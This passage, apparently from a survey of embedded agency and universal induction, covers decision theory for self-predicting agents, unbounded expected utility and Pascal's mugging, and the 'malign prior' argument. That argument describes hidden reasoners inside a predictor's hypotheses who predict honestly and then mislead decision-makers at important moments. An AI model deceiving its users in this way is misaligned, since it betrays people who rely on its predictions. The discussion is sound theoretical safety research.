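So far this is joint AIXI in different terminology, and it needs a class that contains the true universe. That universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to cover. Reflective oracles solve this problem too, but the paper also offers an alternative, the reflective universal inductor. Its programs can query only whether ρ's probability for a given next bit is above some threshold, where ρ is the weighted average of all such programs. This means ρ predicts programs that can query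 its own predictions. The paper proves that a consistent ρ exists for every lower semicomputable universal prior, but not that it is unique.

The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's M than a reflective oracle is, because it leaves out the missing probability of programs that may run forever, which a reflective oracle redistributes. But each program must set a limit in advance on how many queries it will make before its next output bit. Exact planning can require infinitely many queries, so the agents have to approximate, planning further ahead and with smaller errors over time. The agents must also share the same prior, while a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors.

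Several such agents playing a repeated game are in a subjective embedded equilibrium if each one's policy is an embedded best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. An agent may believe that its move is linked to the other players' simultaneous moves, which Nash equilibrium doesn't allow. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a counterpart of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. If every agent's mixture dominates the true universe and gives every finite history a positive probability, then for any ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' beliefs about the rest of the game are within ε of the truth and their play is optimal given those beliefs.

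Outside repeated games with known payoffs, this guarantees little. The paper also proves that, for any environment and any deterministic policies, some set of beliefs makes those policies a subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent only has to believe that departing from its policy would be disastrous. An agent that treats its actions as evidence can also form this belief by taking the departure itself as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

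### Why a simplicity prior links similar agents

The agent's beliefs about itself and about its environment are independent if the weight of every universe is the product of the weights of its two parts, the policy π and the environment ν. The agent then behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent that leaves itself out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures departures from independence by

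$$S=\log_2\frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}\;\approx\;K(\pi)+K(\nu)-K(\lambda),$$

leaving out a constant. This is the number of bits that one saves by describing the agent and its environment together.

Suppose the agent's program takes 100 bits, the rules of a game take 50, and the other player runs the same program as the agent. Describing the agent and its environment separately takes 100 bits and 150 bits, or 250 in total. Describing them together takes perhaps 160, because 10 bits are enough to specify that the other player runs the agent's program. S is the difference, about 90 bits. The limit on the agent's total log loss in this universe falls from 250 bits to 160, so the agent may learn to predict the other player much sooner. The paper proves that S has no upper limit under Solomonoff's prior, whichever universal machine is used.

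A simplicity prior need not make the agent expect a twin, although the paper also suggests that it should, since a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits to describe as one with two different agents. The twin universe is $2^{90}$ times as probable as any one universe with a particular different 100-bit opponent, but there can be nearly $2^{100}$ such opponents. Together they could have about a thousand times the weight of the twin, because it takes 10 bits to say "the same again". The agent may therefore start out thinking a twin unlikely and become convinced only after the other player has matched its moves several times.

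### Acts as evidence in the prisoner's dilemma

Take a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector against 0 for the other player). Suppose that, whichever move the agent makes, it thinks there is a probability q that the other player makes the same one. If it treats its own move as evidence, the expected payoffs are

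$$\text{cooperate: } 3q,\qquad \text{defect: } q+5(1-q)=5-4q.$$

Cooperating is better if 3q > 5 − 4q, which means q is above 5/7 (about 0.71). At q = 0.9, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At q = 0.5, the other player's move is unrelated to the agent's, so cooperating is worth 1.5 and defecting 3.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* works through a case that shows how an agent could come to have such a high q. Two identical agents play repeatedly, care only about the current round, and don't know that they are identical. The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent gives some prior probability to the other being its copy, and otherwise assumes that the other's strategy is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. With these payoffs, cooperating is better exactly when the other agent is more likely than not to be a copy. An independent player's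 chance of cooperating adds the same amount to the value of both moves, so it doesn't affect which is better.

Suppose each agent starts with a 10 per cent credence that the other is a copy of it. That is too low for cooperation, so both defect. Matching moves raise the credence, because a copy always matches and an independent player might not. If an independent player had a 14 per cent chance of defecting in all of the first three rounds, the credence after those rounds is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.14), or about 44 per cent, which is still too low. If the chance of defecting in all of the first four rounds is 8 per cent, the credence rises to about 58 per cent after round 4. Both agents then cooperate in round 5, see another match, and go on cooperating forever. But if an independent player had a 20 per cent chance of always defecting, the credence could never rise above 36 per cent, and both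 agents would defect forever.

An ordinary agent can also cooperate if it considers environments in which the other player's move depends on its own. It would then falsely believe that its cooperation causes the other player's. According to the paper, a large prior weight on such an environment would be hard to justify. This is doubtful because, apart from the payoffs, it is the same copying environment that Wyeth and Hutter call the simplest possible environment.

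### The causal theorist's objection

Causal decision theorists reject the calculation with q because the players move at the same time, so the agent's action can't affect the other player's move. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates, whatever the agent does. Cooperating is then worth 3p and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p, so defecting is better by 1 + p, even if the other player is an exact copy of the agent. On this view, an agent that cooperates is choosing the act that is the best evidence of a high payoff, even though defecting would cause a higher one.

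*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replies that the causal calculation is right only for an agent outside the system it is modelling, whose actions really are interventions. When an agent is inside the universe, its choice is part of the ordinary course of events. If it ignores what that choice indicates about similar agents, it predicts less accurately and earns less. Two evidential twins get 3 each, compared with 1 each for two causal twins.

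The point about predictions is weaker than the point about earnings. A causal theorist can fully expect her twin to do whatever she does, and she correctly predicts that both will defect. She can also learn from her move once she has made it. She holds her twin's move fixed only while she compares her options. David Lewis answered the point about earnings in 1981, when he said of a similar problem that it merely rewards irrational people. A cooperator whose twin cooperates would have got 5 by defecting.

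Lewis's answer is hard to accept for exact copies, because no agent that runs this program ever gets 5 against its twin. It is more persuasive when the players are only similar. At q = 0.75, cooperation still has the higher evidential expected payoff, 2.25 against 2, but a quarter of defectors get 5.

### Can a deliberating agent predict its own act?

Both sides assume that the agent can assign probabilities to its own actions. The philosopher Isaac Levi denied this, arguing that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Suppose Ann doesn't care whether she drinks tea or coffee, and someone offers her a ticket that pays 1 dollar if she chooses tea. She should be willing to pay up to nearly a dollar for it, since she can then choose tea, and just as much for a ticket on coffee. So her prices can't be her credences about what she will choose. Wyeth notes that AIXI fits Levi's description, because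 it plans its decisions and never predicts them.

Ann's case shows that bets are a bad way to measure such credences, but she may still have them. A friend who knows her well may be 90 per cent sure that she will choose tea, and Ann can have the same evidence as the friend. The danger is that she might choose tea because she expects to. An embedded best response avoids this because the value of an action depends only on ρ(e | ha), the probabilities of what would follow it. If those conditional probabilities are the same, the action has the same value whether the self-model assigns it a probability of 0.9 or 0.2. In Self-AIXI, however, predictions of later actions do affect the choice, as the example of the reluctant swimmer shows.

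### Acts of probability zero

Some of the conditional probabilities become undefined when the agent is certain of what it will do. The probability of e given a is the probability of both divided by the probability of a, which is zero if the agent is sure it won't choose a. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore requires the mixture to give every finite history a positive probability, a condition it calls a grain of uncertainty. The mixture meets this condition if it includes one universe in which everything happens at random.

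That prevents division by zero, but the agent's beliefs about unlikely acts may still rest on very little. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it and the other player will both cooperate, and consider two ways of filling in the remaining 0.1 per cent:

| What the remaining 0.1 per cent contains | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players defect | 3 | 1 | Cooperate |
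| Only the agent defects | 3 | 5 | Defect |

As the 0.1 per cent shrinks towards zero, both sets of beliefs approach certainty that both players will cooperate, but they still recommend different moves. To define an equilibrium for agents that are completely certain, the paper therefore has to specify the sequence of less certain beliefs that leads to their certainty. It also defines a less subjective equilibrium, in which an external distribution over permitted universes determines what would happen after each action that nobody chooses. The choice of that distribution largely determines whether twins should cooperate.

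### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that reasons by proof can go wrong in a similar way. In the five-and-ten problem, as Demski and Garrabrant describe it, an agent can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It knows its own program, which searches for a proof that taking the 5 would get it more money. If the agent finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5 dollars, and if I take the 10, I get nothing".

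1. Suppose the agent finds a proof of S. Then it takes the 5 and gets 5 dollars.
2. It doesn't take the 10, so "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. Both halves of S are therefore true.
3. The agent can go through steps 1 and 2 itself, so it can prove that S is true if it finds a proof of S.
4. By Löb's theorem, a system like Peano arithmetic that proves "if S is provable, then S" also proves S. With enough time to search, the agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

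The agent hasn't made a logical error. S is true, but only because the agent leaves the 10-dollar bill on the table.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent considers what would happen if its algorithm gave a different answer. If the algorithm is deterministic, a different answer is mathematically impossible, and nobody has worked out precisely how to reason about such impossibilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* avoids this problem by leaving the agent unsure which program it is. Taking the 10 is then unlikely rather than impossible, and a conditional probability isn't automatically satisfied when its condition is false.

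But the agent can still choose the 5-dollar bill over the 10. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent sure that it will take the 5. Most of the remaining 0.1 per cent comes from universes in which it malfunctions, reaches for the 10 and tears it up. If the agent thinks it has only a 30 per cent chance of getting the 10 dollars when it reaches for the 10, it values that action at 3 dollars. It therefore takes the 5, as it expected, and learns nothing about what taking the 10 would have led to.

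### An evidential agent with an oracle

Wyeth combines several of these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. It has one universal mixture ξ over the whole history, as joint AIXI does, but its hypotheses can consult a reflective oracle. After a history h, it chooses

$$a_t\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\Bigl[\sum_{i\ge t}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;ha\Bigr],$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the discount on the reward in cycle i. The agent picks the act after which it expects the most reward, and predicts its later acts instead of planning them. The oracle makes the agent a member of its own hypothesis class, so the usual convergence theorem applies.

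One benefit is that the agent doesn't assume it will control its future actions. Wyeth's example, which he credits to Samuel Alexander, is a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, planning to behave properly this time. Suppose cleaning a room properly is worth 1, misbehaving there is worth 0 and staying outside is worth 0.5. If the robot has misbehaved on 70 per cent of its visits, self-reflective AIXI values going in at about 0.3, so it stays outside. The same self-distrust keeps the swimmer on the island. Wyeth thinks there may be an inherent trade-off between an agent trusting itself to carry out a plan and being able to learn that it can't.

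Wyeth also finds that, with a reflective oracle, it matters little whether the agent has one joint mixture or two separate ones. The joint mixture includes the combination of the two separate mixtures as one of its hypotheses, and each separate mixture includes the corresponding half of the joint one, so each approach dominates the other. Self-AIXI can more or less learn that it is part of its world, while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. However, the domination constants may be large, and the two approaches can still give different predictions about actions the agent never takes.

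To ensure that the agent learns the value of every action, Wyeth at one point assumes that interference always gives each action some fixed chance of occurring, so the agent explores without choosing to. In a prisoner's dilemma between twins, this random exploration leads an evidential agent to defect, because it breaks the link between the twins' choices. Suppose both twins intend to cooperate, but chance reverses each one's move 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other's. An agent that learns from these accidents finds that when it defects, its twin still cooperates 99 per cent of the time. It therefore values defecting at 4.96 and cooperating at 2.97.

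Wyeth hoped to show that an agent with enough trust in itself would act almost optimally. He assumed that ξ gives a weight of at least 1 − δ to the true description, in which the environment is ψ and the agent is self-reflective AIXI. The theorem was that if ψ is deterministic and δ is small enough, the agent's expected reward is close to the best possible. Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He doubts that it is true as stated, but thinks a "cooperative" oracle might repair it.

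The five-and-ten problem shows how an agent that predicts its own actions can choose the smaller amount. Suppose the agent is 99.9 per cent sure of the true description, which includes the fact that it will take the 5. When it considers taking the 10, it rules out that description, which gives this act a probability of zero. Its expectations about taking the 10 then depend only on the other 0.1 per cent. If nearly all of that probability is on universes where taking the 10 yields nothing, the agent takes the 5, which matches the true description.

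## Hypotheses with huge stakes or hidden agents

Self-reflective AIXI can take the 5-dollar bill because of worlds with a combined probability of 0.1 per cent. Far less probable worlds can determine an agent's choices if the stakes in them are high enough. A short program can also affect those choices if it describes a universe whose inhabitants try to manipulate whoever uses the prior.

### Why expected utility may not converge

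Under Solomonoff's prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's weight, but it can much more than double a number that the program describes. Suppose an agent values outcomes by the number of lives saved, without limit, and considers a family of hypotheses on which pressing a button saves $2^k$ lives. Each program needs 20 bits plus a code for k. With a standard code, k = 32 takes 11 bits, and each doubling of k takes 2 more.

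| k | Program length in bits | Lives saved | Weight × lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 16 | 0.0000005 |
| 16 | 29 | 65,536 | 0.0001 |
| 32 | 31 | 4.3 billion | 2 |
| 64 | 33 | about 10¹⁹ | 2.1 billion |
| 128 | 35 | about 10³⁸ | about 10²⁸ |

Doubling k divides the weight by four but squares the number of lives. The expected utility of pressing the button includes every entry in the last column, and the entries keep growing, so the sum has no finite value. In other programs of about the same length, the button kills $2^k$ people. If we include both kinds of program, the running total swings more and more widely, and its behavior depends on the order in which we add the terms.

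De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that this happens very generally. In his model, the environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers, and the agent has seen its outputs for finitely many inputs. He makes two assumptions:

- The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen. These probabilities may be uncomputable, but they never fall below some positive computable function of the program's position in a list of all programs.
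- The agent's utility for outputs is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least as large as some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of every untested input then fails to converge. To prove this, de Blanc defines B(j) as the largest output that any of the first j programs produces on the untested input. No computable function is an upper bound on B, because a program could compute that function at its own position in the list, add 1 and print the result. For each program that produces one of these largest outputs, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits all the data and predicts an outcome with a utility of at least B(j) in absolute value. The probabilities of these hypotheses shrink no faster than a computable function allows, while the utilities outgrow every computable function. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum are therefore at least 1 in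 absolute value, so the sum cannot converge. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that interacts with its environment forever and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. The extended result assumes that the utility function is unbounded in a way that a program can verify from finite stretches of experience. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined if the function is unbounded above, and undefined if it is unbounded in both directions. More evidence doesn't help, since every hypothesis in the construction fits the data so far and therefore keeps at least its prior weight.

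AIXI's rewards are bounded, and it either has a finite horizon or discounts the future, so the theorems do not cover it. They apply to agents that keep the universal prior but have goals without these limits.

### Pascal's mugging

In 2007, Yudkowsky described a stranger who demands 5 dollars and threatens otherwise to use magical powers to kill more people than anyone could count. He called this Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The threat is almost certainly empty. But it takes only a few words to name an enormous number, so a prior based on description length can't make the threat improbable enough to ignore.

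The opposite possibility, that the stranger will kill the same people if he *does* get the money, cancels the threat only if the two probabilities are almost exactly equal. With $2^{64}$ lives at stake, a difference of $2^{-40}$ between the probabilities still leaves $2^{24}$ expected deaths, or about 17 million.

De Blanc's theorems imply that the agent can't compare paying with refusing, because neither has a finite expected utility, so they don't imply that it will pay. They also show that refusing to deal with muggers wouldn't solve the problem, since the agent's expected utility sum already contains the enormous terms before any mugger approaches it.

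### What the repairs give up

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function the simplest solution because it guarantees that expected utility converges. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises an earlier, different argument for bounds by the game theorist Robert Aumann. If utility had no upper limit, for any probability, however tiny, some prize would be so good that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it.

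A bound on utility makes the agent nearly indifferent between very large outcomes. Suppose the utility of saving N lives is N/(N + 1 billion), which never reaches 1. Saving 99 billion lives has a utility of 0.99, so the agent would rather save 99 billion for certain than take a 98 per cent chance of saving any number, however large. A bound also doesn't stop muggings unless it is fairly low. If the worst possible outcome is $2^{50}$ times as bad as losing 5 dollars, it is still worth paying 5 dollars to avoid a chance of that outcome greater than $2^{-50}$.

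*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* avoids Aumann's conclusion differently, by assigning infinite utility to a long and happy life, so that no gamble on finite prizes can outweigh it. But then even the slightest increase in the probability of such a life outweighs every finite good, so a mugger could offer that increase instead of a finite prize.

Discounting the future works only if the reward in each time step is also bounded, in which case discounting is another way to bound the total reward. Without that limit, a short program can output the reward of $2^{64}$ lives tomorrow. Discounting also makes the agent neglect the distant future. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004 per cent of its value.

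We could instead ignore every hypothesis below some probability, which is a version of de Blanc's suggestion to consider fewer environments. But the true hypothesis may also need a long program. A cutoff at $2^{-40}$ would exclude many mugger hypotheses, but also any description of the real world longer than 40 bits.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a penalty for claimed influence. If N people's lives depend on one person's decision, at most about one person in N can be in that position, so he proposed dividing your probability of being that person by N. The penalty cancels the stakes, so each hypothesis contributes about $2^{-\ell}$ to expected utility, where ℓ is the length of its program, and these contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to the penalised prior. The stakes in his construction outgrow every computable function, so dividing by them makes the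 probabilities shrink faster than his assumption allows.

The penalty makes some truths very hard to learn. If you really could save $10^{100}$ people, you would need an extra 332 bits of evidence to believe it, as much as from watching someone correctly call 332 fair coin tosses. For the numbers in Yudkowsky's story, a lifetime of evidence would not be enough. The agent might still pay the mugger while almost certain that he was lying, because the penalty only reduces his claim's contribution to expected utility to an ordinary size, and strong evidence then multiplies that contribution.

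### What it costs to locate an observer

The other way for a short program to gain influence requires no large numbers. An agent that predicts the images from a camera needs both a theory of the universe and knowledge of which part the camera is recording. *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (Hutter, 2009) shows why this matters with an extreme example. Writing the whole numbers in binary one after another, as 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on, produces a string that contains every finite string, including a complete record of our universe if that record is finite. A very short program prints this string, but we can't use it to predict anything until we specify where in the string we are, which takes about as many bits as the record itself.

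Theories that describe a larger universe can therefore be shorter and yet predict less. Hutter proposes judging each theory together with a description of the observer's place in it, and preferring the pair with the shortest total length. Picking out our planet from the eight in the solar system takes 3 bits. If there are 100 billion stars in the galaxy and 100 billion galaxies, picking out the Sun takes about 73 more. A program in Solomonoff's mixture has to encode all this, as well as the camera, the time and the format of the images, much as Bensinger's hypotheses have to include a bridging rule.

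A program can also produce the right images indirectly. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, compares this to an imaginary version of the programming language Python in which you must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any long program is then to put ordinary Python inside quotation marks and add a command to run it. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts our camera's images might simulate a simpler universe in which somebody is predicting them.

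### Christiano's argument

In 2016, Christiano argued that such detours may dominate the universal prior and make it "malign". His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Short programs simulate lawful universes for a very long time, and in some of them reasoners evolve and spread.
2. Some of these reasoners discover that their universe has a short program, and conclude that what they do affects the universal prior.
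3. Some also care about other universes, and so want to influence important decisions that people there base on the prior.
4. They find places in their own universe from which a short rule would read a string of bits, and they take control of those places.
5. They work out what data a decision-maker elsewhere has seen, and write those data followed by a prediction that suits them.
6. By aiming only at important decisions, they save more bits than it takes to describe their universe and the rule for reading it.

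If all this is right, most of the decision-maker's posterior weight is on programs that contain such reasoners. The reasoners can predict honestly for years and then mislead her when it matters.

Very little of this is proved. A program of ℓ bits that prints the right data contributes $2^{-\ell}$ to the data's probability, and if our own universe is computable, at least one program contains reasoners. The rest is conjecture about what such reasoners would do and how many bits it would take.

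A made-up bit count shows what the last step requires. The reasoners can't know which universe matters, so suppose they choose targets at random, favoring simpler ones. They then need bits to specify our universe, just as the honest program does, but they choose only among places where someone is using the prior for an important decision.

| What the description must specify | Honest program | Program with hidden reasoners |
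|---|---|---|
| The reasoners' universe | none | 100 bits |
| A rule for reading bits out of it | none | 30 bits |
| The reasoners' decision to try this | none | 10 bits |
| Our universe | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| The camera | 220 bits, among all places | 60 bits, among important predictions |
| **Total** | **420 bits** | **400 bits** |

The reasoners' overhead is 140 bits, but their narrower search saves 160, so their program has $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the weight of the honest program. If the narrower search saved only 40 bits, the honest program would have $2^{100}$ times the weight of theirs.

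Nobody knows the real numbers, but Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that suits a given group of reasoners, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these save 30 to 40 bits. He estimates that describing a universe with reasoners might take about 16 bytes, or 128 bits. This includes the rules of Conway's Game of Life (a simple grid of cells that can carry out any computation), an 8-by-8 starting pattern and a rule for reading one cell. He allows a range from 10 to 1,000 bytes, and the claim that so small a pattern could produce intelligent life is a guess. The reasoners would lose on these figures alone, so they need a further saving. The most likely source is that most places in a universe contain no predictor.

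### Can the reasoners find the output?

Cohen (2021), in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, objects that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe which of its events the program prints. For example, a machine with ten internal states, two work tapes and an input tape has 80 separate output instructions, each of which could print 0, print 1 or print nothing. There are $3^{80}$ possible combinations, and nothing inside the universe is evidence for one over another. However intelligent the inhabitants are, on average they can't guess better than the true distribution allows, and a wrong guess wastes their effort.

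Christiano replies that a camera on Earth isn't a natural place to read from either, because any program that prints the camera's images needs many extra instructions to find them. The reasoners only have to do better than a camera that somebody built without thinking about the prior. They can also write their message in many channels at once, such as clumps of matter the size of stars, the most energetic events in their universe, or a quadrillion cameras. He concedes that the camera on Earth has the advantage of coming earlier in history, when less is going on, but thinks this advantage is small.

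This reply seems right about what we should compare, but it doesn't settle the result. Similar points apply to timing. Xu notes that the simplest rules start reading at the beginning of the universe, long before life exists. But the honest program too must skip billions of years before there is a camera. Some very large numbers also have short descriptions, so a rule that starts late can still be simple.

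Cohen also suggests a program that would beat both of those in the table. It would search directly for important predictions, without simulating anyone who wants to influence them, and then predict honestly. In later comments he guessed that this search would take about 30 bits, compared with 96 for the whole route through hidden reasoners, so by the table's figures the program would need only 290 bits. Christiano answered that a signal that a civilisation has deliberately made easy to find is probably easier to specify than an "important prediction". He also found it surprisingly pessimistic to assume, as Cohen did, that only about one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior, though both sets of numbers are intuitions.

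### Can they simulate someone who uses the prior?

In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the reasoners live in a computable universe, so they can't simulate anyone who really uses the prior, which is uncomputable. They can simulate people who use a practical approximation, but such people don't want to wait while a program simulates billions of years of irrelevant galaxies. They would choose a method that favours fast programs, which would give little weight to the reasoners' own universe. So the reasoners can't influence the priors that the people they simulate would use, even though they can influence the universal prior.

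The reasoners may also simulate the person using the method too slowly. If the method runs their universe as one of its programs, their simulation contains a copy of themselves, which runs much more slowly than they do. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the method reads their output, that moment may be far in their own past.

A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of it. The commenter argued that the reasoners need only a good approximation, which it is reasonable to idealise as perfect. nostalgebraist answered with an analogy from physics. Air is almost frictionless, but a theory that sets friction to exactly zero gets the flow around a wing badly wrong, because it leaves out the thin layer of slow air at the surface. Small errors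 in the reasoners' approximation might matter in the same way, because the reasoners are trying to predict something that depends on their own output.

Computing time matters on the receiving side too. The speed prior, which Xu discusses, gives a program less weight the longer it runs, so it might exclude hidden reasoners. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives a reason to doubt that it would. A program needn't simulate the reasoners' universe step by step if it contains a compact and efficient method for working out roughly what they would do.

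### Would they cooperate, compete or bother?

Influencing the prior would take resources that the reasoners could use at home. Christiano thinks they could limit this by trying with a probability of only 1 per cent, which reduces their weight by about 7 bits. Cohen objects that rational agents don't randomise over whether to pursue a goal, so doing so would be another departure from the behaviour that was supposed to arise naturally. Christiano replies that randomising is just one option, and that reasoners who want influence will choose whatever gets them the most influence.

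If many universes contain such reasoners, their efforts might cancel. Xu answers that a program's weight falls exponentially with its length, so one especially simple universe may dominate. A hundred equally simple universes could also each act with a probability of 1 per cent, giving each a hundredth of the influence on average. But Xu also notes that the effort could be pointless, because if everyone realises that the prior is malign, nobody will base decisions on it and there will be nothing to influence.

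### How much does the loss bound protect?

The bound on log loss holds no matter which hidden reasoners the mixture contains. If the honest program is 420 bits long and predicts every bit with certainty, the mixture can give the true next bit a probability below 1 in 1,000 at most 42 times.

This theorem rules out permanent deception about a computable source. But the errors can come late, and a single error may do serious harm if a great deal depends on it. The bound also doesn't cover predictions that nobody tests, such as what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. And if people act on the predictions, the data depend on an uncomputable prior, so there may be no computable honest program to compare the predictions with.

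Xu considers the objection that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one that always predicts honestly. That would be true if cheating required a separate instruction, as in the programs that print a million 0s before changing to 1s. Here the reasoners themselves decide to cheat, so their program needs no extra instruction.

### Is the prior at fault?

Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, explains that he used to reject the argument because he thought the universal prior was the correct way to reason. On that view, if the prior implies that we are probably in a simulation whose owners may interfere, we should believe it, and nobody has attacked anything. He changed his mind because the prior leaves out our knowledge that any predictor of our universe is a physical part of it. Solomonoff's prior doesn't assume that it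 runs on a computer, so it doesn't favor data from a computer's sensor over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. The honest program therefore needs extra bits to specify that its data come from a sensor attached to a decision-maker. Hidden reasoners don't need most of those bits, because decision-makers are the only targets they care about.

Wyeth calls the universe with the predictor Predictoria and the one with the reasoners Adversaria. Dai had offered him a comparison in which both have the same laws of physics and differ only in their starting conditions, so the laws take the same number of bits to describe in each. Adversaria could run a trillion physical reconstructions of Predictoria, each about as easy to locate as the original. A trillion equally probable copies together have about as much weight as one copy with a description 40 bits shorter. Dai adds that Adversaria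 could stop each reconstruction after interfering and start again from an untouched one, so the reconstructions' share wouldn't shrink over time.

Wyeth accepts much of this but thinks the threat should diminish over time. A description of a simulation with interference also has to specify when the interference happens, and only a few moments have short descriptions. As Predictoria passes these moments without seeing anything odd, it should become more confident that nobody will interfere. Becoming confident could take a very long time, and the danger would remain greatest around important decisions.

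He also says that Adversaria must be simple, evolve intelligent life fairly early, and have enormous computing power, and that its inhabitants must care a great deal about other universes, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. They may also have to coordinate with their rivals, although none of them can compute the prior they are all trying to influence. He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that the prior probably isn't malign "in practice". He compares the argument to telling people that, since it is so surprising that they are thinking beings and not rocks, a thinking being must have created them and may punish them for disobedience. An agent using Solomonoff's prior gives this kind of argument more weight than we might, because the prior really does assign a low probability to the agent being inside a robot.

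A prior that expects its data to come from a predictor would remove that surprise, but *Some problems with making induction benign* finds that the reasoners have another strategy. They can build many predictors, feed each of them the data that the real one has seen, and then show them whatever continuation they like. Most predictors with those data would then be ones the reasoners built. The predictors needn't be simulated, since a civilisation with many galaxies could build them on real planets made to resemble Earth.

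Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, concludes that the argument doesn't need Solomonoff's prior. In his story, people ask an honest oracle whether their president, looking back in ten years, will be happier if they go to war with their alien neighbours or if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice. But the oracle infers that for every real decision of this kind, other civilisations run millions of low-compute simulations of an oracle facing it, and that most of those civilisations have values closer to the aliens' and will show a satisfied president to any simulated oracle that recommends giving in. So it predicts that the president will be happier if they give in. Any predictor that takes seriously the possibility that it is being simulated could reason like this. With Solomonoff's prior, the only difference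 is that the simulations get more weight because they have shorter descriptions, rather than because there are more of them.

Kosoy takes a similar view in a review of Xu's post. She thinks the danger arises for any powerful reasoner that prefers simple explanations and forms hypotheses directly about its own observations. Unlike Matolcsi, she blames the last of these features, a diagnosis close to Wyeth's.

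Matolcsi thinks people asked the oracle for the wrong thing. A real choice may affect a whole civilisation's future, while the same choice in a simulation that takes little compute affects almost nothing. Suppose there are a million simulations for each real case, but the real decision matters a trillion times as much as a simulated one. The oracle should then be almost certain that it is in a simulation, even though the real case matters a million times as much as all the simulations together. People who care about the consequences should therefore weight each possibility by its importance, and would go to war.

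This remedy relies on the same multiplication as Pascal's mugging, in which a large stake outweighs a small probability. It also needs a measure of importance that is correct before any learning. As *Some problems with making induction benign* points out, if the measure overvalues some region of space, the reasoners can give their zoo planets access to that region, and the weighting will then favour the zoos.
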